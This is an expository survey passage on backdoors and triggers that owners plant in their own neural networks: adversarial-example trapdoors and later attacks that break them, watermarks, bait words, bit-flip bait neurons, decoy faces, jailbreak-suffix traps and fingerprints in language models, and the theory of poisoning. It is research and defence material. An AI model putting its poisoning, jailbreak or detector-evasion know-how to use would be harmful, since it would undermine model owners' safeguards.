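| Dataset | Labels | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, trapdoored | Lowest detection rate among the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 94.1 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 94.0 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 94.8 |

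With only one label protected, the lowest detection rate was 93.8%, and Shan and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 2%, lowered detection somewhat, and the lowest rate with all labels protected was 88.3%.

They also ran three earlier detectors on the same attacks. Averaged over the six attacks, trapdoors caught 97% or 98% on every dataset. The best of the earlier detectors, MagNet, caught between 93% and 95%, usually with more false positives. Another, feature squeezing, caught only 33% of the single-step attacks on CIFAR-10. Researchers had already found ways around all three, so they were weak baselines.

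In a more informative test, Shan and colleagues varied how confident the network had to be in the wrong answer. Requiring high confidence usually makes an adversarial example more robust. When they raised the required confidence in one of the attacks, detection by a third method, based on the local geometry of activations, fell below 2%. Trapdoor detection stayed at 97% or higher and reached 100% at the highest settings. They think a search for a very confident answer is less likely to stop at a minor natural weakness and more likely to follow the trapdoor's strong shortcut.

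Clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, but the relative increase in errors was sometimes large. The face network's error rate doubled, from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the digit network's rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, where the original network already got 12.7% of images wrong, the extra errors would be hard to notice. The table gives one average per network, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs or whether some classes lost more accuracy than others. In the BadNets road-sign experiments, average accuracy fell slightly, while accuracy on one class fell much more.

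The paper also gives inconsistent ratios of trapdoored to clean training images. Its text gives 1 to 10 for three of the datasets and 1 to 100 for the face dataset, but its list of settings gives 1 to 2 for all four. This matters for repeating the accuracy results because Shan and colleagues expect a higher ratio to put clean accuracy at risk. In their tests, detection failed only when the ratio was very small, below about 0.03 for traffic signs.

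Training took up to 50% longer, with the traffic-sign and face networks needing 30 passes through the data instead of 20. Even the face network learned all 1,283 trapdoors, each with a success rate of at least 97%, although Shan and colleagues had wondered whether a network would have enough capacity for so many. They suspect that trapdoors interfere with one another when there are many, which would explain why detection was slightly worse than with a single protected label.

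### The full cost on traffic signs

Clean accuracy measures only how the trapdoors affect the network's answers. A deployed system also has to act on the detector's alarms, some of which will be false.

The traffic-sign test set contains 12,630 images. The original network gets about 341 of them wrong, and the trapdoored one about 467. The trapdoors therefore cost about 126 correct answers:

$$12{,}630 \times (0.973-0.963) \approx 126$$

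At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector also flags about 630 normal images:

$$12{,}630 \times 0.05 \approx 630$$

There are five times as many false alarms as extra errors, though some false alarms may be on images that the network misclassifies anyway. If the system discards every flagged image, it correctly classifies between 91.3% and 95.0% of normal images, depending on this overlap. That is 2.3 to 6 points below the original 97.3%, whereas the published accuracy table shows a loss of 1 point.

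The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens after an image is flagged. A website that checks uploaded photographs could send flagged ones to a person for review, but a self-driving car approaching a junction must decide right away how to respond to a flagged sign. Attacks are also likely to be rare, so false alarms can outnumber real detections. If ten images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean images will find nine or ten, along with about 500 false alarms.

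The owner can choose a stricter threshold. At 2%, false alarms on the test set fall to about 250, but the detector misses up to 11.7% of attacks instead of up to 6%.

### Similar accuracy, different networks

The accuracy table suggests that trapdoors barely change a network, but another experiment suggests otherwise. Shan and colleagues considered an attacker who had obtained the original network, from before the owner added trapdoors, and searched it for adversarial examples. Attackers often search a substitute model this way, because an adversarial example that fools one network can also fool another trained on similar data.

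Across six attacks and three datasets (all but MNIST), adversarial examples made on the original network produced the intended label on the trapdoored one at most 3% of the time. In eight of the 18 combinations, none did.

The researchers also gave an attacker full knowledge of the trapdoors and let the attacker retrain the network to stop responding to the patterns. This lowered the triggers' success rate from 99% to about 2%. Adversarial examples made on the cleaned traffic-sign network no longer resembled the trapdoor, and the detector caught only 7.4% of them. But they rarely fooled the trapdoored network, with a success rate of at most 6.7% over the same three datasets. Another attacker sent queries to the trapdoored network and trained a substitute on its answers, but the substitute learned the trapdoors as well. The detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples made on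 the substitute.

The original traffic-sign network misclassifies 2.7% of the test images and its trapdoored version misclassifies 3.7%, so both must be right on the same 93.6% of the images or more. Yet they respond very differently to slightly altered versions of those images, which an ordinary test set doesn't include.

The trapdoors may not account for all of this difference. The attacks counted as successful only if the second network gave the exact wrong label the attacker had chosen, which is a demanding test. An example that only just crosses one network's decision boundary can easily fall short of another's. Isolating the trapdoors' effect would require knowing how often such examples transfer between two ordinary networks trained separately, which the paper does not report. Shan and colleagues call their result definitive and conclude that attackers who rebuild the original network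 will fail, but the result supports that conclusion only for the six attacks they ran.

### Stronger attacks on the defence

After a conference had accepted the paper, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence with attacks designed specifically for it. In two and a half hours, he reduced the baseline version's detection rate to 0%, even with the detector set to flag 10% of normal images (*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, 2020).

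Shan and colleagues reported the problem in the final version of their paper and proposed two changes. In the first, the detector compares only a small random selection of neurons with the signature, and the owner can switch to a new selection at any time. In their earlier tests, about 900 neurons drawn at random from the later layers of the traffic-sign network were enough to detect over 96% of standard attacks. The second change gives each label several trapdoors instead of one.

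Shan and colleagues tested both changes on MNIST. An attacker who knew the trapdoors exactly succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original design, but only about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of neurons. Adding more trapdoors made little further difference. Against an attacker who didn't know the signature, the two changes together brought the success rate below 40%. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that the attacks break the basic defence. A detector that misses almost 40% of attacks is also much weaker than the one in their main results, which missed at most 6%.

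Carlini didn't examine the amended version and left open how strong it was. A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues attacked the defence on CIFAR-10 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), and they describe the random selection of neurons as part of its design. At a false positive rate of 5%, every attack succeeded. Even when the detector could flag half of all normal images, which would make it useless, at least 92% of attacks succeeded. Shan and colleagues had reported that attacks under the same limit on changes to the image succeeded 2% of the time. They later confirmed that the new adversarial examples, which Bryniarski and colleagues had sent them, escaped detection.

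That test assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, which the original threat model rules out. However, *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that secrecy would save the defence. He and colleagues developed a black-box attack, which needs no view of the defence's inner workings, and report that it was effective against several configurations and variants of the trapdoor design.

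The published figures alone could have raised doubts. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a reliable detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a network with a detector accepts a normal image and classifies it correctly, and either flags or correctly classifies every version of it within distance $\epsilon$. Suppose an attacker then moves the image by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the altered image, the network labels it correctly. If the detector flags it, we can search all the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original image is in range. Any input the search finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the network gives it the correct label. Using that label for the altered image gives a classifier that is correct for any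 change up to $\epsilon/2$.

The search would take far too long to run in practice. But Tramèr argues that a shortage of training data seems to limit classifiers' robustness more than a shortage of computing power does, so even a slow classifier of this kind would be a surprising achievement. He applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. Most of the detectors' designers had tested a fixed set of attacks and concluded that the detector would withstand all attacks.

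Trapdoors weren't among the 14, but the same calculation works for them. For a lower bound on the share of images that the network handles correctly, Tramèr subtracts the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. On CIFAR-10, Shan and colleagues limited four of their attacks to changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and the detector missed at most 2.7% of those. The trapdoored network's ordinary error rate was 13.1%:

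$$100 - 5 - 2.7 - 13.1 = 79.2$$

If the detector had been as reliable against every attack of that size, there would have to be a classifier that withstood changes of 4 levels on at least 79% of images. The best classifier that Tramèr cites, which was trained specifically to resist such changes, also reached about 79%. The trapdoor figures were therefore possible, but they would mean that a small network, trained with a few faint squares on some of its images, had matched the best result in the field.

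## Other triggers that owners plant in their own models

Besides catching adversarial examples, owners plant triggers to prove that a copied model is theirs, to protect a model's memory from tampering, or to keep its training data private. The loss in clean accuracy ranges from nothing measurable to almost five percentage points.

### Proof of ownership

A company that sells a trained network can't easily stop a buyer from copying the file and reselling it. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed using a backdoor as a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner. They gave random labels, such as "automobile", to 100 abstract images unrelated to the network's task, then trained the network on these images along with the ordinary data. Each trigger is a whole image rather than a pattern that can be added to other images.

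To check a suspect model, the owner runs the 100 images through it and compares its predictions with the secret labels. This doesn't require access to the parameters. An unrelated network with ten labels should match on about ten of the images by chance. In tests on CIFAR-10, an unmarked network matched on seven and the marked network matched on all 100.

A match alone would not convince a judge, because anyone could run 100 odd images through someone else's model, write down the answers and present them as a secret. The owner therefore has to publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and answers beforehand. Nobody can read them until the owner reveals them, and the owner can't change them in the meantime.

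Adi and colleagues report these clean accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | No watermark | Watermark from the start of training | Watermark added to a finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42 | 93.81 | 93.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01 | 73.67 | 73.62 |
| ImageNet | 66.64 | 66.51 | – |

No difference exceeds 0.4 points, and on CIFAR-10 the marked networks did slightly better. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain these differences, although the paper gives only one figure per network.

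The paper also contains a proof that the watermark preserves accuracy. If the marked network errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs outside the trigger set, then its overall error is at most

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + \frac{n}{|D|}$$

where $n$ is the number of trigger images and $|D|$ the number of possible inputs. The second term is negligible, since there are vastly more possible images than trigger images. But the proof assumes that planting the backdoor leaves the network accurate everywhere else, which is the very thing an owner would want to know. The evidence for that is in the table.

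A thief may try to remove the watermark by training the network further. Adi and colleagues tested this with as much data and as many passes through it as the owner had used. Watermarks present from the start of training survived nearly intact. Those added to a finished network were weaker, and the harshest retraining removed much of the watermark on CIFAR-100. When the researchers adapted a watermarked ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, it still gave the secret label for 24% of the trigger images, compared with 0% for an unmarked ImageNet network. However, they had to put back the original output layer to check this, which an owner who can only send queries to a thief's adapted model couldn't do.

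### Bait words for text classifiers

Some attacks on text classifiers use a short phrase that produces the wrong label when added to almost any text. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2021) gives an example in which adding "zoning zoombie" to "this movie is awesome" changed a classifier's label from positive to negative. Such two-word phrases cut one film-review classifier's accuracy to 1.7% on negative reviews and 0.4% on positive ones.

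The DARCY defence uses words as trapdoors to catch attackers who search for phrases that trigger a particular label. For each label, the owner chooses bait words, adds them to training texts from other classes and gives those texts the bait's label. "Awful" would be poor bait for the positive label because the classifier would have to unlearn its ordinary meaning. DARCY therefore selects words that already make the classifier less likely to choose the other classes. For positive film reviews, it chose "reactive" and "utilizing".

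A second network takes the output of the classifier's last layer as input and estimates whether the text contains bait words. Searching the text for the exact words wouldn't be enough, because an attack may use similar words instead.

Le and colleagues tested three types of classifier on four datasets. With five bait words per label, they caught between 95% and 100% of attacks by people who didn't know about the defence. The false positive rate was below 2% in seven of the 12 combinations, but reached 11% for one news classifier. When attackers avoided the most promising words, one bait word per label was often too few, and in one case detection fell to 1.6%. Five bait words still caught at least 85% of these attacks.

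They measured clean performance with F1, which combines recall (the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its predictions for that class that are correct). According to the abstract, F1 stays within one point of the original, but this is true only on average. With one bait word per label, a film-review classifier's F1 fell 4.3 points, from 78.9 to 74.6. With five, it fell 1.6 points. More bait is unlikely to do less harm, so much of the difference is probably variation between runs. Across all 12 combinations, the average loss was about 0.9 points with one bait word and 0.4 with five. The paper's text instead reports an average improvement of 0.34 points, which is hard to reconcile with its table.

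### A secret pattern of pixels

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2021) used less targeted bait for images. A secret key selects some pixels and sets their new values. The owner stamps this pattern on part of the training set and gives the stamped images random wrong labels. The network learns to associate the pattern with a change of label, so an attacker who follows the gradient tends to reproduce part of the pattern. A detector then examines the selected pixels in every incoming image.

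In the HoneyModels results table, 69.5% is the detector's overall accuracy on MNIST, counting harmless images as well as attacks. The abstract, however, reports it as the share of adversaries that HoneyModels can reveal. The detector caught only 54.0% of the attacks on MNIST and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 50.5% and wrongly flagged 37.8%, for an overall accuracy of 56.3%. These figures imply roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless images, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

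Abdou and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy slight, but they show it mainly as curves. On MNIST, they lost 12% of accuracy when stamping and relabeling up to 90% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell steadily as that share rose. Even a small loss would be hard to justify for a detector this weak.

### Bait for attacks on memory

Some attackers change the stored model instead of its input. A program can flip bits in a network's weights by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row of the memory chip that holds them. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that reduced a network to random guessing by flipping 13 bits out of 1.2 billion. Continuously checking every weight would be slow, and the most damaging bits depend on the data the attacker uses to search for them.

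Liu and colleagues made a few neurons more attractive to such attackers. They multiplied the neuron's output $o$ by a factor $\gamma$ and divided the weights $w$ that carry it forward by the same factor:

$$\frac{w}{\gamma}\,(\gamma\, o) = w\,o$$

The next layer receives the same value as before. But if an attacker changes the stored weight by $\Delta w$, that value changes by $\gamma\,\Delta w\,o$ instead of $\Delta w\,o$. With $\gamma = 2$, the same flip changes the value twice as much, so an attacker looking for the most harmful flips is likely to choose it. The owner has planted this weak spot in the parameters, and the input contains no trigger.

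The defence records the sum of these weights and checks it while the model runs. If the sum has changed, it restores the weights from a protected copy. Liu and colleagues tested six networks against three standard attacks and four designed to avoid the bait, and the defence detected every attack. Recovery was less reliable, with between 78% and 98% of the damaged models returning to within three points of their original accuracy after the standard attacks, and between 64% and 90% after the other four.

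Planting a trigger greatly reduced the number of neurons that had to be checked. In a small CIFAR-10 network, a method that watched randomly chosen neurons had to check at least half of them to detect more than 90% of attacks. The version with the planted trigger detected every attack by checking 2.8% of the neurons, and it added about 10% to the running time.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Based on the equation, we would expect no drop, but these networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, so half of 7, which is 3.5, has to be rounded. Liu and colleagues also tried retraining the network to raise the chosen outputs, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

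### Decoy faces

A face-recognition model can reveal what the people in its training set look like. In a model inversion attack, someone with a copy of the model uses an image generator to search for a realistic face that the model confidently identifies as a particular person. The result can resemble that person closely.

In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) planted a separate trigger for each of 1,000 people. Each trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole image and makes up 2% of its pixel values. Adding a trigger to anyone's photograph makes the model output the name of the person assigned to that trigger. An attacker searching for a face that the model gives that name can then find one that contains the trigger but reveals nothing about the person's real features. The defense doesn't need to detect the attack, because the attack returns the wrong face. When Liu and Chen compared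 the resulting faces with the trigger's signature, as in trapdoor detection, 79% of those from the strongest attack matched.

Liu and Chen judged each attack by whether a separate classifier recognised the reconstructed face as the right person. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 95.8% to 6.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.4%, which means about a third more errors. Some of that drop may come from the random crops, flips and rotations they added to training, rather than from the triggers.

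Three earlier defences lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.3 points, and the strongest attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time against each. Trap-MID protects far better than they do, for a similar loss of accuracy.

The shape of the trigger also mattered. When Liu and Chen used the small scattered squares that Shan and colleagues had used against adversarial examples, the strongest attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An inversion attack penalises faces that look unnatural, so it tends to avoid visible squares.

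Trap-MID was much weaker against attacks that first train a substitute model on the original's outputs for ordinary photographs. These photographs don't contain the triggers, so the substitute may not learn them. Two attacks of this kind succeeded 42% and 61% of the time, compared with 68% and 79% on an unprotected model.

### The costs side by side

| Work | What the owner plants | What happens in an attack or theft | Reported protection | Clean-accuracy drop, in points |
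|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 100 images with random labels | The copied model gives the secret labels | All 100 labels matched before any retraining | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Le and colleagues | Five bait words per label | A second network recognises the bait | 95–100% of basic attacks caught | −1.5 to 1.8 (F1) |
| Abdou and colleagues | A secret pixel pattern | The attack image contains part of the pattern | 54% of attacks caught on MNIST | Described as slight |
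| Liu and colleagues | Neurons that are sensitive to bit flips | The sum of the protected weights changes | All tested attacks detected | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Liu and Chen | A faint pattern for each person | The attacker reconstructs the wrong face | Strongest attack's success cut from 96% to 6% | 4.8 |

A negative figure means that the altered model did better. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by the last column. The watermark probably loses the least accuracy because it concerns images that no ordinary user would submit. Trap-MID probably loses the most because the network has to learn 1,000 barely visible patterns as well as 1,000 faces, with only about 27 training photographs per person.

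### Language models

Owners of language models now plant triggers both to catch attacks and to prove ownership. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defends against jailbreak suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a harmful request so that the model complies. It uses 100 rare tokens as traps. Further training makes suffixes that contain a trap token score slightly better in the attacker's search, while keeping the harmful answer itself unlikely. The search should therefore either stall or end in a suffix that the owner can identify by counting trap tokens.

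On three open models, the share of attempts that produced an untraceable jailbreak fell from 53% to 1%, mostly because more attacks failed. Only 8.3% of attempts produced a jailbreak, and tracing caught 88% of those. False alarms on harmless text were at most 0.4% for two models but 3.3% to 6.4% for the third. Du and colleagues report little loss of general ability and say the defence withstands attackers who adapt to it. Shan and colleagues' image trapdoors also did well in their designers' tests, before other researchers attacked them.

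Some defences called honeypots have no trigger. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train a model so that a successful jailbreak is more likely to produce a useless answer.

To prove that they own a model, developers use secret pairs of prompts and answers, usually called fingerprints. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a range of these methods. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers plant pairs of 16-token prompts and one-token answers in a model with 8 billion parameters. A language model has no single clean accuracy, so they measure harm by the model's scores on general benchmarks. They then train the model further on ordinary instructions and count how many secret answers it still gives.

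### When a planted trigger becomes a liability

All these methods depend on secrets, but the damage from a leak differs between them. If a watermark's trigger images leak, the owner can no longer rely on them to prove ownership. Showing the images in a dispute also reveals them, and a thief can then retrain the model to label them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets and revealing one at a time, but a network can hold only a limited number before its accuracy suffers. They also outline a proof that would keep the images secret, but leave a practical version as an open problem.

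Language-model fingerprints have similar weaknesses. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *DNF* that prompts made of rare tokens are easy to filter out, and that fixed prompt-answer pairs are fragile once they leak or someone trains the model further. According to *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), harmless prompts can also trigger a fingerprint, which affects ordinary users. *MEraser* (2025) presents a way to erase fingerprints and finds that existing designs face a trade-off between secrecy and reliable verification.

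Bait can fail to protect a model if attackers learn about it. DARCY's detection rate dropped sharply when attackers had access to the detector, no matter how many bait words the owner had planted. Attackers can also avoid bait neurons, which are deliberately sensitive, if they know where they are. Liu and colleagues responded by making other neurons less sensitive, which raised the number of bit flips needed to ruin a small network from 14 to as many as 243. But if the checks stop working, each flip in a bait neuron does more damage than one in an ordinary neuron.

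Trap-MID carries a more direct risk. When Liu and Chen let the attacker use the trigger signatures, the reconstructed faces looked much more like the real ones. Anyone who obtained a person's trigger and could submit a digital image to the system could probably also impersonate that person. The triggers are designed to make a face-recognition system accept a stranger as a protected person. They succeed more than 99% of the time, and the basic defence has no detector to stop them. Liu and Chen criticise an earlier defence because it might lead to the same error.

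## Why accuracy on normal inputs can survive

The usual explanation for a backdoor's small effect on clean accuracy is that the network has spare capacity. Normal inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the trigger moves an input outside that part. A network with enough capacity can learn a separate rule for triggered inputs without changing its outputs on normal ones.

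Each MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels, and almost all of the $256^{784}$ combinations look like static. The corner pixel that BadNets used as its trigger is dark in every original image, so the ordinary training data contain no examples of how a network should treat a bright one.

An experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues also supports this conclusion. They put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave those images a false label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a network was trained on, the more strongly it favoured the false label when the square was present, but its output on clean images did not change.

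### A classifier with two features

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On normal inputs, $x_1$ is +1 or −1 and equals the correct label, while $x_2$ is always 0. The trigger sets $x_2$ to 2, and the attacker wants the answer +1. Consider classifiers of the form

$$h_c(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x_1 + c\,x_2)$$

On normal inputs the second term is zero, so the classifier is correct for any value of $c$. On a triggered input whose true label is −1, the score is $-1+2c$, which is positive if $c$ is greater than ½. With $c=1$, the rule $\mathrm{sign}(x_1+x_2)$ therefore classifies every normal input correctly and labels every triggered input +1.

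Clean training and test data contain no information about $c$, but a classifier of this form can fit poisoned examples with $x_1=-1$, $x_2=2$ and the label +1 only if $c$ exceeds ½. Training on clean data could also produce such a value by accident. The result would be a backdoor nobody planted, like those that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models.

Now suppose that 1% of normal inputs have $x_2=2$, half of them from each class. The classifier with $c=1$ labels all of these inputs +1, so it gets half of them wrong and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 99.5%. The attacker can't avoid this loss, because these normal inputs are identical to triggered ones and a classifier has to give identical inputs the same label.

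### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned the idea of spare room into a quantity. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, $h^*$ the one that labels everything correctly, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of normal inputs. Take $k$ non-empty sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, that don't overlap. The class $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise these sets if, for every way of assigning them labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, it contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

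$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. It counts the arbitrary extra rules that a classifier could contain without changing its answers on normal inputs. In the two-feature example it is at least 1, because $c=0$ and $c=1$ agree on all normal inputs but give the input (−1, 2) opposite labels. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, with normal data confined to $s$ of them, it is at least $d-s$.

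Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce. The number of poisoned examples needed is of the order of

$$m \approx \frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attempt fails. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, measures the flexibility of the class $\mathcal{H}$ by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If the capacity is $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once.

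The proof assumes that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ fits all the clean and poisoned examples, so training reaches zero error, though perhaps with a different classifier. A standard theorem guarantees that any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes no mistakes on a large enough random sample will rarely make one on new inputs from the same source. Manoj and Blum apply this theorem separately to the clean and poisoned examples. Clean accuracy is guaranteed only if the clean sample is also large enough, and a similar formula gives the required size.

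The formula for $m$ does not include the size of the clean dataset, so the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data. Souly and colleagues later observed the same thing in language models, where 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. The formula, however, would let $m$ grow with model size, because larger models generally have a larger VC dimension. This difference may arise because the formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer may be enough.

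The converse also holds: with a capacity of zero, no attack can succeed in Manoj and Blum's sense, which requires both error rates to be as low as the attacker likes. Let $X$ be the set of triggered inputs whose true label is not the target. If normal inputs sometimes fall in $X$, a successful attack mislabels them as well, and

$$\text{clean error} \;\gtrsim\; \text{attack success rate} \times \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}(X)$$

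In the example with 1% of unusual inputs, this is 100% × 0.5%, the half percentage point found above. If normal inputs never fall in $X$, the backdoored classifier agrees with $h^*$ on normal inputs and disagrees with it on $X$, so the capacity was at least 1 after all. The inequality relies on the classifier erring on normal inputs in $X$ as often as on triggered ones. This is true when $X$ is a single point, but less certain when normal inputs are concentrated in a part of $X$ where the attack tends to fail.

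### Data that leave no room

In Manoj and Blum's example of zero capacity, a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, and the normal data fill a convex region around the origin. Any other boundary would misclassify some normal inputs.

The two-feature classifier would then lose clean accuracy in proportion to the attack's success rate. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both vary uniformly between −1 and 1, with the sign of $x_1$ still the correct label. For $c$ between 0 and 1, $h_c$ mislabels the normal inputs between the true boundary and its own tilted one, which make up a fraction $c/4$ of all normal inputs. A trigger that sets $x_2$ to 1 works on a fraction $c$ of the inputs labelled −1. An attack success rate of 4% therefore lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point, and a rate of 100% lowers it by 25 points.

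A trigger that sets $x_2$ to 20, far outside the normal range, reduces clean accuracy much less. It needs only $c=0.05$ to succeed every time, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.25 points. The zero-capacity result doesn't cover this trigger because it applies only to inputs inside the region. Image formats restrict inputs in a similar way, since no pixel can be brighter than the maximum.

A flexible enough model can fit a backdoor without losing clean accuracy even when normal inputs cover the whole input space. Manoj and Blum consider inputs between 0 and 1, where the correct label changes $s$ times as the input increases, and a learner that may choose any rule with up to $d$ changes. The learner can use two spare changes to switch the label at a single point and back again, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. A single point has probability zero, so switching its label doesn't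 reduce clean accuracy. In practice, the switched label would cover an interval of some width and reduce accuracy in proportion.

These theorems need strong assumptions. They assume that there are only two labels, each covering at least 2% of normal inputs, and that some available classifier gets every normal input right, which rules out ambiguous photographs. They also assume that training always finds a classifier with zero training error, that the trigger never changes an input's true label, and that the attacker knows both the distribution of normal inputs and the correct classifier. For linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum showed that the attacker doesn't need this knowledge if the data occupy few enough of the available dimensions, because a random direction will probably work as a trigger.

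Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly. But their VC dimension is so large that the sample-size formulas explain little about why the networks work on new inputs, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge. Their theorems show that, under stated conditions, a backdoor can barely reduce accuracy on normal inputs, but not how much accuracy a particular network would lose.

### Signs of conflict in the training data

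The value of $c$ can't be determined from a clean test set, but the poisoned training set sometimes contains evidence of the attack. In the original two-feature example, every normal input lies at a distance of 1, called the margin, from the honest rule's boundary. After the attacker adds the example (−1, 2) with the label +1, no straight boundary that fits all the data has a margin above 0.71. A learner who expected a margin of 1 would know something was wrong.

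Manoj and Blum proved a general version for linear classifiers, in which the clean data have a margin of $\gamma$ and the trigger moves an input by at most $\gamma$. The learner looks for a weight vector no longer than $1/\gamma$ that scores every example at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Such a vector exists for the clean data but not once enough poisoned examples are added, because the score would have to rise from −1 or less on some normal input to +1 or more on its triggered version. A rise of 2 over a distance of at most $\gamma$ requires a weight vector of length at least $2/\gamma$, twice the limit.

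Larger triggers fall outside the guarantee and can be harder to notice. If the trigger in the example changed $x_2$ to 20, the best margin would fall only from 1 to 0.995. To notice the drop, the learner also has to know what the margin would have been without the poison.

Adversarial training can expose larger triggers if the learner knows which triggers the attacker might use. The learner trains the classifier to give each example its stated label under every one of those triggers. The clean example (−1, 0) then requires the answer −1 at (−1, 2), where the poisoned example requires +1. No classifier can satisfy both, so the training loss stays high and the learner rejects the dataset. If the loss is low, the classifier resists all of those triggers. On MNIST, Manoj and Blum found that this loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

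They also compared removing poisoned examples before training with learning a trigger-resistant classifier directly from the poisoned data, and found the two approaches nearly equivalent. Suppose at most a third of the examples are poisoned, and a filter keeps almost all the clean ones while leaving a set that some classifier can fit robustly. Adversarial training on that set then gives a classifier that also resists the triggers on new inputs.

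Conversely, a method that learns a resistant classifier from poisoned data can also be used to filter out the poisoned examples. The classifier gives triggered examples their true labels, so the learner can discard examples whose labels in the data differ from the classifier's. This direction of the proof allows at most a sixth of the data to be poisoned, and the learning method must tolerate twice the share of poisoned data that the filter handles. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to their analysis.

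Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, notes that most existing defences filter the data, and that nobody had known whether a robust learner had to do so. The theorems suggest that it does, at least indirectly, but they concern how much data a defender needs, not how long the computation takes. An efficient robust learner yields an efficient filter, and vice versa, only when adversarial training is also efficient, as it is for some linear classifiers.

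### Clean error when the data are noisy

In real data the classes overlap and few directions are completely unused, so the useful question is how much clean error a given trigger causes. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived limits on it. They measure error as the gap between the predicted and true probabilities of a label. If the attacker poisons a share $\rho$ of the data by adding a fixed vector $\eta$, then, for long enough triggers,

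$$r_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \frac{r_{\text{poi}}}{1-\rho} \;+\; \frac{C}{(1-\rho)^{a}}\; h\!\left(\frac{\|\eta\|}{4}\right)^{a}$$

Here $r_{\text{poi}}$ is the model's error on the poisoned mixture it was trained for, and $C$ and $a$ are constants that depend on how one measures error. The function $h(r)$ is the share of a class's normal inputs that lie at least $r$ from the class average along the trigger's direction, for whichever class has the larger share. The bound for triggered inputs has the same form with $\rho$ in place of $1-\rho$, so it becomes weak when the attacker poisons very little of the data.

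More training data usually reduces the first term but not the second, which depends on how far the trigger reaches beyond the normal data. If normal inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, a trigger of length 8 gives $h(2)$, or 4.6%. Doubling the length gives $h(4)$, about 0.006%. For a fixed length, the attacker does best by pointing the trigger in the direction where normal inputs vary least.

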